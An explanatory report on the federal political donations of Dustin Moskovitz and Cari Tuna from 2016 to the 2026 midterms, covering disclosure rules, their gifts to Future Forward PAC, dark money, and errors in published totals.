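# Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's political donations in US federal elections

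## The donors, the rules of disclosure and their first large gifts in 2016

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, an American couple, have ranked among the largest donors to Democratic groups in US federal elections since 2016. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg and other Harvard students in 2004, then left in 2008 to start Asana, a work-management software company. The couple's fortune began with his Facebook shares and was already above $10 billion by 2016. Tuna was a reporter for the Wall Street Journal until 2011, the year the couple founded Good Ventures, the foundation through which they plan to give away most of their wealth. A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell led to the organisation now called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which looks for causes and recommends grants to large donors. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz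 and Tuna say the foundation has given more than $5 billion so far. The money has gone to problems such as malaria and lead poisoning, and to preparing for pandemics and increasingly powerful AI systems. The couple make their political donations separately, in their own names.

### Where a large cheque can go

Federal candidates, parties and political committees report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. The recipient determines how much one person may give and how much the public can learn about the donation. The 2025–26 limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

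| Recipient | One person's limit in 2016 | Limit in 2025–26 | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $2,700 per election | $3,500 per election | Donor, date, amount, employer |
| National party committee | $33,400 a year | $44,300 a year | The same |
| State party | $10,000 a year | $10,000 a year | The same |
| Ordinary political action committee (PAC) | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year | The same |
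| Joint fundraising committee | Its members' limits added together | Its members' limits added together | The whole cheque, then each member's share |
| Super PAC | None | None | Donor, date, amount, employer |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | None | Campaign spending, but usually no donors |

One person can give a candidate up to $7,000 in the current two-year cycle because the primary and general elections have separate limits, as the law firm Covington explains in *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Each spouse has a full set of limits. National parties may also keep separate accounts for conventions, legal proceedings and buildings, and one person can now give $132,900 a year to each.

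In August 2016 Moskovitz and Tuna each gave $416,100 to the Hillary Victory Fund, a joint fundraising committee for Hillary Clinton's campaign, the Democratic National Committee and state parties, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Democratic megadonor bankrolls Republicans for Clinton super PAC*. A joint fundraising committee lets a donor write one cheque, which it divides among a candidate and several party committees, and the sums get large because there are many state parties. Each gift equals the sum of $2,700 for the campaign, $33,400 for the national party and $10,000 for each of 38 state parties.

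The largest donations go to super PACs, which may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. They may spend this money for or against candidates but may not coordinate that spending with the candidates. A hybrid PAC has one account that works this way and another that is subject to the ordinary contribution limits. Future Forward PAC, later the largest known recipient of the couple's donations, is a hybrid PAC.

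A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, reports its campaign spending to the FEC but generally need not name its donors, as ProPublica's *Contributions to Top Dark Money Spenders* explains. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit but not the people who funded it. Outsiders can sometimes trace the money through other public documents, as the advocacy group Issue One did for nearly $763 million of contributions to 14 such groups. That required a research project, whereas anyone can find a super PAC's donors with a simple search.

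### How published totals go wrong

Even the disclosed money is easy to miscount, and most of the conflicting figures for this couple come from a few mechanical errors.

Committees file on a schedule, so any total covers only the reports filed by that day. The Center for Public Integrity published its count in late October 2016, using filings that ran to 19 October. That count could not include another $1 million that Moskovitz gave to a political committee on 2 November, six days before the election, which appears in ProPublica's *Itemized Receipts for Filing 1131841*. Committees also correct their reports long afterwards. ProPublica's *Hillary Victory Fund* lists amended versions of three of the fund's 2016 reports, filed between August and November 2017.

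Joint fundraising makes it easy to count the same money twice. The fund reports the full cheque, and each party committee then reports its share under the original donor's name, so anyone who adds up every line for a donor on the FEC's site will count both. Amended reports can also cause double counting, because they repeat lines from the originals. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, has a page called *Federal Election Campaign Contributions* with what appears to be Moskovitz's record. It lists two contributions to the Kentucky Democratic Party, both dated 24 August 2016 and totalling $20,000. The legal limit was $10,000 for the year, so this is probably one gift entered twice.

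The other common mistake is to attribute a person's donations to their employer. Committees must ask larger donors for their employer, and websites that track donations often add up gifts by employer. In August 2016 Fortune (2016) described a list of Clinton's top donors that included the law firm Morgan & Morgan, although all the money had come from individuals and none from a company PAC. Moskovitz's employer is Asana, and such rankings have since listed "Asana" as one of the biggest backers of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Companies may legally give to super PACs, but the filing for the $1 million gift of 2 November 2016 shows the code for an individual, with "Asana" in the employer column. A gift from the company Emerson Collective in the same filing has the code for an organisation.

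### Before 2016

The couple had given almost nothing to federal candidates before 2016, though news reports disagreed about the amount. Bykowicz (2016), in *Facebook co-founder promises to pledge $20 million to defeat Trump*, an Associated Press story that PBS carried, counted one contribution of $5,200, made in 2013 to Sean Eldridge, a Democrat who lost a race for a House seat in New York. Eldridge is the husband of Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder. CNN (2016) counted two cheques to Eldridge, also totalling $5,200. The New York Times' *Dustin Moskovitz, Facebook Co-Founder, Pledges $20 Million to Aid Democrats* (2016) put Moskovitz's earlier federal giving at roughly $10,000, most of it to Eldridge.

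In the 2014 cycle one person could give a candidate $2,600 per election, so Moskovitz could legally give Eldridge at most $5,200 for a primary and a general election. The LittleSis page lists three contributions to Eldridge, all dated 26 February 2013, totalling $10,400, exactly double that limit. The simplest explanation is that Moskovitz gave $5,200 and the campaign's filings list it twice, once whole and once as two halves of $2,600. That would account for one contribution, two cheques and three database entries, but it is a guess. Half of the money could also have been attributed to Tuna, who had her own limit.

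### "Compelled to Act"

On 8 September 2016, two months before the election, the couple published an 800-word essay on the website Medium, "Compelled to Act", announcing that they would give $20 million to help Democrats win.

Moskovitz and Tuna objected that Donald Trump and the Republican Party were running on a "zero-sum vision", a false contest between their own voters and the rest of the world. Their main example was immigration, where they thought Republican policies would hurt citizens and non-citizens alike. They described Trump's promises to people whom the economy had left behind as "quite possibly a deliberate con". They also thought this election differed in kind from earlier ones. Mount (2016), in *Facebook’s Co-Founder Just Pledged $20 Million to Defeat Donald Trump*, quotes them calling it a "referendum on who we want to be", with tribalism on one side and tolerance and interdependence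 on the other. They had always voted for Democratic nominees, but they considered themselves independent thinkers and did not support every part of the party's platform. They wanted the money to signal to Republicans that a campaign "built on fear and hostility" would provoke people into opposing it.

The couple also wrote that they had "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections". The forum post *New story about Dustin Moskovitz* reproduces a passage from a news story in which they explain why they gave anyway. Following the same reasoning as in their philanthropy, they said that they believe in doing as much good as they can, and that this meant "using the tools available to us".

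By that standard, it is unclear whether another $20 million for Democrats was money well spent. Clinton's campaign and its allied groups had already raised over $435 million, compared with $160 million on Trump's side, according to Mount. CNN observed that Democratic groups were not short of cash, but thought the gifts might give them new options in the race for Congress as well as against Trump. A quarter of the pledge was for organising voters in battleground states, not for more television advertising. Moskovitz later regretted getting involved too late, according to the story in the forum post.

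People in politics found the gift strange. Donors at that level normally have years of smaller giving behind them, and Chris Lehane, a Democratic strategist, called this one "a unicorn-type campaign gift" (Politico, quoted in Salon's *The Democrats’ Koch brothers?*, 2016). The gift also put Moskovitz at odds with the investor Peter Thiel, a Trump delegate who sat on the boards of both Facebook and Asana (Honan, *Facebook Co-Founder Commits $20 Million To Help Democrats Win In 2016*).

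### What they promised

The September pledge had two large named items:

- $5 million for the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, the super PAC of an environmental group
- $5 million for For Our Future, a super PAC that labour unions and the hedge fund manager Tom Steyer had set up to get out the vote

Moskovitz and Tuna planned to split the other $10 million among the Hillary Victory Fund, the Democratic campaign committees for the Senate and the House, MoveOn.org Political Action, Color of Change PAC and several other groups. MoveOn is a progressive organising group, and Color of Change campaigns for Black Americans.

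The couple did not say how they split that second half, but contribution limits meant that most of the $10 million had to go to groups that could take unlimited sums. Two maximum cheques to the Hillary Victory Fund, plus two each to the ordinary accounts of the Senate and House committees, come to $965,800. HuffPost noted that the list included unnamed nonpartisan get-out-the-vote organisations. Charities may do that kind of work without reporting to the FEC, so some of the money was unlikely to appear in FEC data.

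A month later the couple promised more, but the reports conflict. Mount (2016), in *Peter Thiel Pledges $1.25M to Trump, but Clinton Is Still Killing It*, reports that Moskovitz announced up to $15 million on 8 October for political advocacy and get-out-the-vote groups. Geidner, in *Facebook Co-Founder Commits Another $8 Million To Democrats*, reports that a Saturday evening post promised $8 million, including $5 million for Priorities USA, the main super PAC supporting Clinton. These are probably the same announcement, since 8 October was a Saturday and The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* also connects the $15 million with Priorities USA. The lower figure may cover only the partisan groups. However, Geidner places the first pledge "earlier this month", which does not fit an October date for the second.

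Moskovitz had not given $35 million when The Forward's headline said he had. That figure was the total of the two pledges, and the second was for "up to" $15 million.

### What they gave

The Center for Public Integrity found that by late October 2016 the couple had given more than $21 million to federal candidates and groups that year, all of it on the liberal side. They had therefore exceeded their first pledge before the election. The largest later tally comes from InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of political groups that the conservative Capital Research Center publishes. It lists $18,478,200 from Moskovitz and $7,880,900 from Tuna for 2016, about $26.4 million in total, and cites searches of the FEC's site by donor name.

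InfluenceWatch is a hostile source that calls many of the recipients "far-left", but its amounts for Moskovitz's gifts to Priorities USA, the League of Conservation Voters, For Our Future and Color of Change match those in a separate list of donations on LittleSis. InfluenceWatch describes Priorities USA as a nonprofit, whereas LittleSis lists the $6 million as going to Priorities USA Action, the super PAC. LittleSis must be right if the gift is in the FEC's data under Moskovitz's name.

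The table lists the September promises alongside the gifts. The amounts come from InfluenceWatch, except those for R4C16 and the Hillary Victory Fund, which come from the Center for Public Integrity.

| Recipient | September pledge | Moskovitz gave | Tuna gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Conservation Voters | $5 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| For Our Future | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
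| MoveOn.org Political Action | Part of the other $10 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Color of Change PAC | Part of the other $10 million | $1.653 million | – |
| Hillary Victory Fund | Part of the other $10 million | $416,100 | $416,100 |
| Priorities USA Action | Not named | $6 million | – |
| R4C16 | Not named | $250,000 | – |
| People's Action | Not named | – | $165,000 |
| Not Who We Are PAC | Not named | – | $125,000 |

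These gifts total $23.5 million. For Our Future got the amount the couple had promised, and the League of Conservation Voters got $2 million more than promised. Priorities USA Action, which was not on the September list, received more from Moskovitz than any other recipient and accounts for most of the amount above $20 million.

R4C16, an unusual recipient, was a super PAC of "Republicans for Clinton" founded by two former officials of the George W. Bush administration. It ran an anti-Trump mobile billboard in Las Vegas and helped minor-party supporters in swing states swap votes with Clinton supporters elsewhere. The group presented itself as a grassroots movement of concerned Republicans, yet about 70 percent of its income through 19 October came from Moskovitz. John Stubbs, one of the founders, saw no contradiction and said the group's mission was "country above party".

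InfluenceWatch's total is too high, apparently because it counts some gifts twice. It lists $832,200 from Tuna to the Hillary Victory Fund, exactly twice the $416,100 that the Center for Public Integrity found and twice what the fund's members could together accept from one person in a year. It also lists $2,700 from Tuna to Clinton's campaign, $33,400 to the Democratic National Committee and $300,000 to state parties, all of which appear to be shares of the same cheque. Her listed gifts add up to $7.78 million, close to the stated $7.88 million, only if all these entries are included. Moskovitz's listed $384,000 to state parties is also close to the $380,000 that his own cheque would have sent them, which suggests the same error.

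Subtracting all of that, about $1.1 million, leaves roughly $25.2 million. A reasonable range for the couple's disclosed federal giving in 2016 is therefore $23.5 million to $25.2 million. The lower figure counts only the recipients in the table, and the upper one is right only if the rest of InfluenceWatch's total is accurate. Either figure is more than the first pledge but around $10 million short of the two pledges together. Some of the difference may have gone to the nonpartisan voter groups, and the couple may never have given some of it, but FEC data cannot show how much falls into each category.

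## The 2020 election and Future Forward PAC

In 2020 Moskovitz gave most of his political donations to one committee, Future Forward PAC, which was two years old and almost unknown until a few weeks before the election. In 2016 he and Tuna had spread their donations across many established Democratic groups.

### The PAC and its nonprofit

Future Forward USA Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, set up the PAC in 2018, ahead of Joe Biden's presidential campaign, according to FactCheck.org's *Future Forward USA PAC (FF PAC)*. Chauncey McLean, the PAC's president, was the Democratic Party's director of media tracking in 2012, when he used data to aim television ads at the most persuadable voters. InfluenceWatch's *Future Forward PAC (FF PAC)* names two other co-founders, Gaurav Shirole and Jon Fromowitz, who had both worked on Barack Obama's campaigns. McLean later told the New York Times, "We keep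 a low profile because we're just not the story," as quoted in Fox News' *Biden's primary 2024 outside PAC propelled by dark money group*.

As a hybrid PAC, Future Forward could have given directly to candidates, but by mid-October 2020 it had given them nothing. It had spent $65.3 million on independent expenditures, the FEC's term for messages that openly urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with candidates or parties.

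The nonprofit Future Forward USA Action was also the PAC's largest source of money, giving over $61 million of the $151.4 million that the PAC raised in the 2020 cycle. The Sixteen Thirty Fund, another Democratic-leaning nonprofit, gave over $7 million. Neither has to name its donors, so the original source of about 45 percent of the PAC's money is unknown.

### Why the ads came so late

The PAC began 2020 with $6,882.88 in the bank. It spent much of the year testing ads and bought little airtime until late September. Recode, Vox's technology site, first reported the PAC's spending on 20 October, and several other outlets then reported Recode's findings.

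Recode, quoted by Political Wire, described technology billionaires who had studied for years how to get the most from each extra dollar of political spending. Moskovitz was making his "single biggest public bet yet" on evidence that television ads work best just before Election Day, presumably because their effect wears off. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*, also citing Recode, says he had done extensive research on how to influence voters. He had regretted getting involved too late in 2016, and in 2020 most of his money again arrived in the last weeks, this time deliberately.

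His influence on the PAC's decisions is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley-backed super PAC to spend $100M on TV ads for Biden* calls him "a key figure in driving its advertising strategy" but gives no details. The other summaries of Recode's story say only that he and the PAC held the same view of late advertising.

The PAC's other main idea was to make many ads and air only the best. Its own team and outside ad makers produced more than 100, and about a dozen had aired by 20 October, according to a Recode story quoted in The Washington Times (2020). Later that month, Kim reported for ABC News that the PAC had aired 14 different ads nearly 60,000 times in total.

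The PAC's accounts fit this plan. In September it raised $20.1 million, spent $6.3 million and ended the month with $18.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Ff Pac OCT MONTHLY* (2020). It then spent $57.7 million in the first two weeks of October.

### What the PAC bought

Future Forward PAC spent $150.8 million in the 2020 cycle, including more than $141 million on independent expenditures, the second most of any liberal political committee. More than $100 million of that went out in the last five weeks. FactCheck.org breaks down the spending by race:

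| Race | Independent spending |
|---|---|
| President, supporting Biden | More than $74 million |
| President, opposing Trump | About $54 million |
| Senate, Texas (for MJ Hegar, against John Cornyn) | Almost $11 million |
| Senate, Maine (against Susan Collins) | About $1 million |

The PAC's strategists thought mostly positive ads would help Biden more than sharp attacks on Trump, according to the Washington Examiner. About 42 percent of the presidential spending went to opposing Trump, though this figure is rough because one ad can both support Biden and oppose Trump. In several of the ads Kim describes, doctors and health workers criticised Trump's response to the pandemic and then contrasted it with Biden's plans for testing and free vaccines. Another ad combined clips of Trump saying that the virus would disappear and that he liked to play it down.

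In a memo to donors about the Texas race, which Recode obtained, Future Forward and Senate Majority PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Democrats, estimated that Hegar had a 23 percent chance of winning. They thought that heavy advertising in the last two weeks could raise this to between 35 and 55 percent. Future Forward was considering spending $28 million in Texas but spent less than half of that, and Hegar lost. Her loss is weak evidence against the forecast, because even the optimistic estimate gave her only about an even chance.

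It is also hard to say whether the presidential ads worked. Anita Dunn, a senior adviser to Biden, later said that the campaign had been impressed by their effectiveness and by the testing behind them. She gave no measurements, and Biden's team was then promoting Future Forward as its main outside group for the next election. Biden's victory is consistent with the ads having had a large effect or almost none.

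### One filing in detail

FF PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2020), filed on 20 October, covers 1 to 14 October. It is a useful example of what FEC data can establish, because the PAC had very few donors and received most of its money for the year to date in those two weeks.

| Donor | Date in October | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future Forward USA Action | 2nd, 8th and 9th | $29,000,000 |
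| Dustin Moskovitz | 1st | $5,000,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 9th | $5,890,000 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | 7th | $5,000,000 |
| Patty Quillin, a philanthropist | 14th | $1,000,000 |
| Four other people | Various | $120,250 |
| Total | | $46,010,250 |

The form lists a year-to-date total of $21,890,000 beside each of Moskovitz's two October gifts. Because both lines show the same figure, it must be his total at the end of the reporting period, not a running count. Subtracting the two gifts leaves exactly $11 million given between 1 January and 30 September. The form assigns his money to the "non-contribution account", the PAC's super PAC side, so no limit applied.

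Tuna gave the PAC nothing in her own name in those two weeks. She is not on the list of donors, and the individual gifts listed add up to the PAC's total receipts to the dollar, so no other gift, even a small one, is missing from the list.

The PAC had $18.4 million at the start of October. It received $29 million in anonymous money from the nonprofit Future Forward USA Action and $17 million from other donors, and it spent $57.7 million. Without the nonprofit's money, it would have had $35.4 million and would have needed to raise another $22 million or buy fewer ads.

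But the filing does not show who gave the nonprofit that $29 million. It lists only the nonprofit's name and address, and the address is the same as the PAC's, including the box number. Moskovitz could have given the nonprofit all, some or none of the money. He supplied 24 percent of the PAC's receipts that fortnight in his own name, but his total share may have been higher.

Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, told Kim that he couldn't recall so much dark money from an affiliated nonprofit in the final stretch of an election. Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public can't identify. Preserve America, a super PAC that ran a similar late campaign for Trump, had reported no money from dark money groups. Most of its funding, $75 million, came openly from the casino owner Sheldon Adelson and his wife Miriam.

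### His total for the year

The October report stops nearly three weeks before the election, so Moskovitz's later gifts should appear in the PAC's post-election report, which was due on 3 December. FactCheck.org puts his final total at "almost $46 million", which made him the PAC's largest individual donor.

The exact figure is probably $45,890,000. If so, he gave another $24 million after 14 October, more than in the rest of the year. His donations would also account for 30 percent of everything the PAC raised in the cycle, and more than half of what did not come from the two nonprofits.

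Other published figures range from $20 million to over $90 million, and it is possible to explain most of them:

- Recode, and the many outlets that repeated its story, printed $22 million. This is the $21.89 million from the October filing, rounded up. The Markup's *Big Tech’s Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) still had "more than $20 million" in late December, although the post-election report had been due weeks earlier.
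- Gulf News' *Billionaires who funded 2020 US election campaign* printed $24 million around election day. A week after the election, Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) said that the couple had spent roughly as much as in 2016, which it put at over $24 million. These figures seem to cover all recipients, so they are probably the $21.89 million plus some smaller gifts. They can't be the $24 million that he apparently gave after 14 October, because no FEC report from the PAC had yet covered that period.
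- LittleSis lists $46,890,000, exactly $1 million more than the likely total. The extra million may be a gift from July that Fox Business describes as coming on top of the $22 million. If he made that gift in July 2020, the year-to-date total already includes it and LittleSis has probably counted it twice. If he made it in July 2019, then $46.89 million is right for the two-year cycle and $45.89 million is right for 2020 alone.
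- InfluenceWatch lists $91,780,000, which is exactly twice $45,890,000.

InfluenceWatch's figure of $92 million for Moskovitz can't be right, because the PAC received only about $83 million from all donors other than Future Forward USA Action and the Sixteen Thirty Fund. InfluenceWatch probably double-counted, since it appears to have made the same error for other people. It lists Bankman-Fried at $10 million and Quillin at $2 million, twice the amounts in the October filing, and FactCheck.org's figure for Bankman-Fried over the whole cycle is still $5 million. The error doesn't affect every donor, since InfluenceWatch lists Kathryn Murdoch at $540,000, the same amount that Kim reports. This pattern would make sense if the PAC had amended some of its reports and InfluenceWatch had added up both versions.

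### Other recipients

It is harder to establish what else the couple gave in 2020. LittleSis has the most useful list for Moskovitz, but its totals combine all years, and for some recipients they combine several donors. These are the entries that could belong to 2020:

| Recipient | Listed amount | Donors in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Majority PAC | $3,500,000 | Moskovitz |
| Biden Victory Fund, a joint fundraising committee | $1,461,200 | Moskovitz and Sean Parker |
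| Civic Innovation USA | $500,000 | Moskovitz |
| Democratic Grassroots Victory Fund | $440,000 | Moskovitz |

The list does not separate Moskovitz's share from that of Parker, Facebook's first president. Biden also used a fund with the same name for his next campaign, so some of that money may be from after 2020. If the other three entries all date from the 2020 cycle, they bring Moskovitz's disclosed giving to about $50.3 million.

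There is no comparable list of recipients for Tuna, only a rough upper limit on her 2020 giving. SomaliScan's *Tuna, Cari*, a page on an unofficial site that republishes FEC data, counts 18 federal gifts from her across all years, totaling $9.15 million. The site should not be relied on, but its largest entries match Tuna's known gifts from 2016. Subtracting those gifts, which total nearly $7 million, and an $850,000 gift in 2018 leaves about $1.3 million for everything else, including 2020. If the count is complete, nearly all of the couple's disclosed federal giving in 2020 was therefore in Moskovitz's name. The site also lists $15.76 million in state-level donations from Tuna, which FEC data does not cover.

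### The claim of another $50 million

Schleifer (2024) reported in *DustinBucks*, a story for the news site Puck, that Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million to elect Biden. That figure agrees well with the disclosed gifts. Schleifer added that the real number, including dark money, was "probably more like twice that, I'm told". The story's summary gives the amount as "up to $100 million".

Schleifer supports the second half of that claim only with "I'm told." He covers political donors professionally and may well have had good sources, but in that sentence he doesn't name them or the groups that received the money. His figure is also an estimate ("probably") given as a round multiple, not a total of actual gifts.

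The claim is at least compatible with the amounts of anonymous money that were moving around. Nonprofits must report the grants they make on their tax forms, as Sludge (2026) explains. Fox News used these forms to trace $79.5 million of Future Forward USA Action's money to four nonprofits that the consulting firm Arabella Advisors managed:

- $55.8 million from the Impetus Fund
- $15.2 million from the Sixteen Thirty Fund
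- $6.7 million from the North Fund
- $1.8 million from the Hopewell Fund

The Impetus Fund was created on 1 July 2020 and had no website. Its tax forms show $67 million of income in that election cycle, apparently from one anonymous donor. It passed on nearly all of this, most of it to Future Forward USA Action and the rest to groups such as America Votes and the Center for Voter Information.

Fox News does not name Moskovitz as the anonymous donor who gave $67 million, and the tax forms it describes do not identify the donor. The amount also doesn't closely match the roughly $50 million that Moskovitz is claimed to have given in secret, and several other Democratic donors could have afforded a $67 million gift.

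## The 2024 election and the 2026 midterms

Moskovitz's disclosed donations came to about $50.7 million in the 2024 cycle, almost exactly what he had given in 2020. Future Forward PAC had nearly quadrupled in size by then, so his share of its funding fell from 30 percent to less than 10 percent. The amount he and Tuna gave for the 2026 midterms is much less clear.

### The total for 2024

The $50.7 million figure comes from a donor ranking by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in US politics. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) reports the ranking. Moskovitz came ninth. Of the top ten donors, OpenSecrets classed only Moskovitz and Michael Bloomberg, who gave $64.3 million, as solidly Democratic or liberal. Elon Musk came first with $291.5 million, almost six times as much as Moskovitz.

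This is a minimum, because the ranking leaves out money given to nonprofits that don't name their donors. Bill Gates, for example, isn't on the list, although he and Bloomberg each reportedly gave $50 million to one such nonprofit, Future Forward USA Action (Sludge, 2024). A disclosed gift of that size would have put Gates in the top ten, ahead of the investor Marc Andreessen at $42.4 million.

Tuna seems to have given nothing in her own name. OpenSecrets ranks some other married donors as couples but lists Moskovitz alone. SomaliScan is a poor source, but its *Cari Tuna* page is consistent with this, showing no federal gift from her after April 2019.

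It is harder to say where the $50.7 million went, because the ranking gives only totals. Wikipedia's article *Dustin Moskovitz* credits him with $10 million to Future Forward PAC in support of Kamala Harris and "a further $38 million via Asana". These are the main published figures:

| What the figure covers | Given by | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fundraising cheque to Biden's campaign | March 2024 | $929,000 | Schleifer |
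| Moskovitz to Future Forward PAC | Some point between Biden's withdrawal and the election | $3 million | Washington Examiner |
| Moskovitz to Future Forward PAC | Date not stated | $10 million | *Dustin Moskovitz* |
| "Asana" in support of Harris | Date not stated | $38 million | *Dustin Moskovitz* |
| Moskovitz to all disclosed recipients | Whole cycle | $50.7 million | Newser |

The $38 million that the Wikipedia article attributes to Asana is almost certainly Moskovitz's own money, grouped by employer. It probably includes the $10 million attributed to him, so the two figures probably shouldn't be added to make $48 million. This fits the article's 2020 figures, which put Asana's contributions at around $45 million, nearly all of it directly from Moskovitz and Tuna. That is very close to the $45.89 million that Moskovitz probably gave Future Forward PAC that year. A ranking by employer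 should already include any gift he made to the PAC as an individual.

There is no good evidence that Asana itself donated. It was a loss-making public company at the time, and spending $38 million on an election would have been very strange.

The totals alone don't prove that the $38 million includes the $10 million, because the two add up to $48 million, which is still less than $50.7 million. If they do overlap, Moskovitz gave about $12.7 million to other recipients, presumably including committees for Senate and House races. If they are separate, he gave the others only $2.7 million. Some of the $3.5 million that LittleSis lists for Senate Majority PAC may be part of this remainder, but that entry combines several years.

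### Before and after Biden withdrew

The couple's first known gift of the cycle went to Biden. Schleifer reported in March 2024 that they had written "at least one" cheque for $929,000 to the campaign after Moskovitz met the president to discuss AI safety. Schleifer again relied on unnamed sources ("I'm told"), but the amount is credible because it matches the $929,600 legal maximum for Biden's joint fundraising committee. That limit was made up of $6,600 for the campaign, $413,000 for the Democratic National Committee's accounts and $10,000 for each of 51 state-level parties. Each spouse could have given that much, but if SomaliScan's list is complete, only Moskovitz did.

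Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024 and Harris became the candidate. Biden's committees stayed open under new names. The Biden Victory Fund became the Harris Victory Fund, and Biden for President became Harris for President. FEC data can therefore show a cheque written for Biden in 2023 as a gift to Harris.

A Washington Examiner profile published between Biden's withdrawal and the election reported that Moskovitz had given Future Forward $3 million and had sent cheques to the Harris Victory Fund and Harris for President. The last two could be new gifts to Harris, or they could be his earlier cheque for Biden and the campaign's $6,600 share of it, which would appear as a separate line.

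Most of Moskovitz's money probably came after Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. According to the profile, which cited the New York Times, he was widely expected to give Future Forward large sums closer to the election. If he gave the PAC $38 million in total, about $35 million of it came after the profile's count.

A separate estimate also suggests that Moskovitz gave much of his 2024 money late in the race. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) puts his donations to Democrats at more than $55 million over the four years to September 2024. If that period includes the last weeks of the 2020 campaign, when he gave Future Forward PAC about $35 million, then he gave only around $20 million between that election and September 2024. At least $30 million of his 2024 total would then have come in the last weeks of the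 race, as in 2020.

### A smaller share of a much larger PAC

Future Forward PAC, registered as FF PAC, raised $25.3 million in 2023 and spent $1.4 million of it, according to its year-end report. Its post-election report shows that it raised $532.3 million between 1 January and 25 November 2024.

| | 2020 cycle | 2024 cycle, to 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised by the PAC | $151.4 million | $557.6 million |
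| From Future Forward USA Action | Over $61 million (40%) | About $264 million (47%) |
| From Moskovitz | About $46 million (30%) | Probably about $38 million (7%) |

Moskovitz's share of the PAC's funding in 2024 is uncertain, but it would have been only 9 percent even if all of his $50.7 million had gone to the PAC. The PAC could have run much the same campaign without him that year, whereas in 2020 it would have had to cut its plans substantially.

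The nonprofit had become a far more important donor to the PAC than any individual the PAC named. SomaliScan's *Future Forward USA Action* lists the nonprofit's transfers by date, and the two largest that the post-election report also covers match that report exactly. The nonprofit sent the PAC $8 million in December 2023 and $25 million in two payments in April and June 2024. After Biden withdrew, it sent at least $225 million more.

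The largest transfer, $90 million, is dated 17 October 2024, one day after the period covered by super PACs' last pre-election reports. It became public only when the PAC filed its next report on 5 December. The date may be a coincidence. On 2 November, Sludge wrote that, for the first time in modern history, a presidential nominee's largest funder was a group that hides its donors. At that point it could count only $136 million from the nonprofit, about half of the eventual total.

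Part of the trail behind the nonprofit has since come out. Shaw (2026), in *The 'Dark Money' Web Behind the Biden-Harris Campaign*, used new tax filings to trace $173 million that reached Future Forward USA Action from three other nonprofits:

- Brick by Brick Foundation: $86 million
- Our American Future Action: $48.8 million
- Evidence for Impact: $38.25 million

Brick by Brick has no public website. It raised most of its money in the year to June 2024 and spent almost nothing, then spent nearly all of it the following year, which included the election. None of the three groups discloses its donors. A donor to Brick by Brick was therefore three steps away from the advertisement their money bought, and only the last step, from Future Forward USA Action to the PAC, appears in FEC data. Moskovitz may have given to one of these groups, but the tax filings Shaw describes don't show whether he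 did.

Allied groups also gave money to each other. Future Forward gave tens of millions of dollars to America Votes, which coordinates voter outreach, and the PAC's post-election report shows $7 million from America Votes during 2024. Adding up what every Democratic group raised would count some of these dollars more than once.

The PAC spent nearly everything it had. On 25 November it held $64,727 in cash and owed $47.3 million.

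### The dispute over the ads

Future Forward tested ads in 2024 in much the same way as in 2020, but on a much larger scale. It first surveyed voters, then drafted possible ads, showed them to more respondents, ranked them and revised the best. The PAC ran more than 14 million surveys during the campaign and tested about twenty alternatives for each ad that aired. It used GCJ Research, a firm set up by two of the PAC's co-founders, Gaurav Shirole and Jon Fromowitz.

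The PAC also continued to favor late advertising and reserved airtime months ahead for the end of the race. Of its $455.5 million in independent expenditures in 2024, it reported $174.3 million, or 38 percent, in the filing that covers the period starting 17 October.

Some of Harris's advisers objected to how Future Forward used the money. They wanted the PAC to target particular groups, such as Black voters, while Future Forward wanted messages that worked across a broad range of people. Because of the ban on coordination, the campaign could not give the PAC instructions.

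The PAC answered mainly by citing its tests, in which broad messages did well. This evidence is less conclusive than it sounds, because a test that ranks ads by their average effect on all respondents will favour broad messages almost by design. An ad that strongly affects Black voters and nobody else will get a low score, even if those voters could decide a swing state. Surveys also measure candidate preference better than they predict turnout, and raising turnout is a common reason to target a party's usual supporters.

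There is also a good argument for the PAC's side. A television ad reaches whoever is watching, so an ad for a narrow group is wasted on much of its audience. Canvassers may be better suited to targeted work, and Future Forward paid for some of that through its grants to America Votes. Harris's defeat doesn't settle which strategy was better, since nobody can observe what would have happened with the other one.

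### The midterm elections

The couple's giving in midterm years is poorly documented but appears to be smaller than in presidential years. SomaliScan lists about $2.05 million from Tuna for the 2018 cycle, including $1.85 million to a single committee.

It lists no federal gifts from Tuna for 2022. It does show $9.5 million between December 2021 and April 2022 for a California ballot measure on detecting and preventing pandemics, given to a committee of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Moskovitz probably made less than $20 million in federal gifts for 2022, since Brice and Rapp's estimate leaves only about that much for the whole period from the 2020 election to September 2024.

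No one seems to have published a total for either spouse for 2025 and 2026. As of February 2026, the latest gift in SomaliScan's record for Tuna was $50,000 in April 2019. Committees had filed their 2025 reports by then, so she probably made no large federal gift that year.

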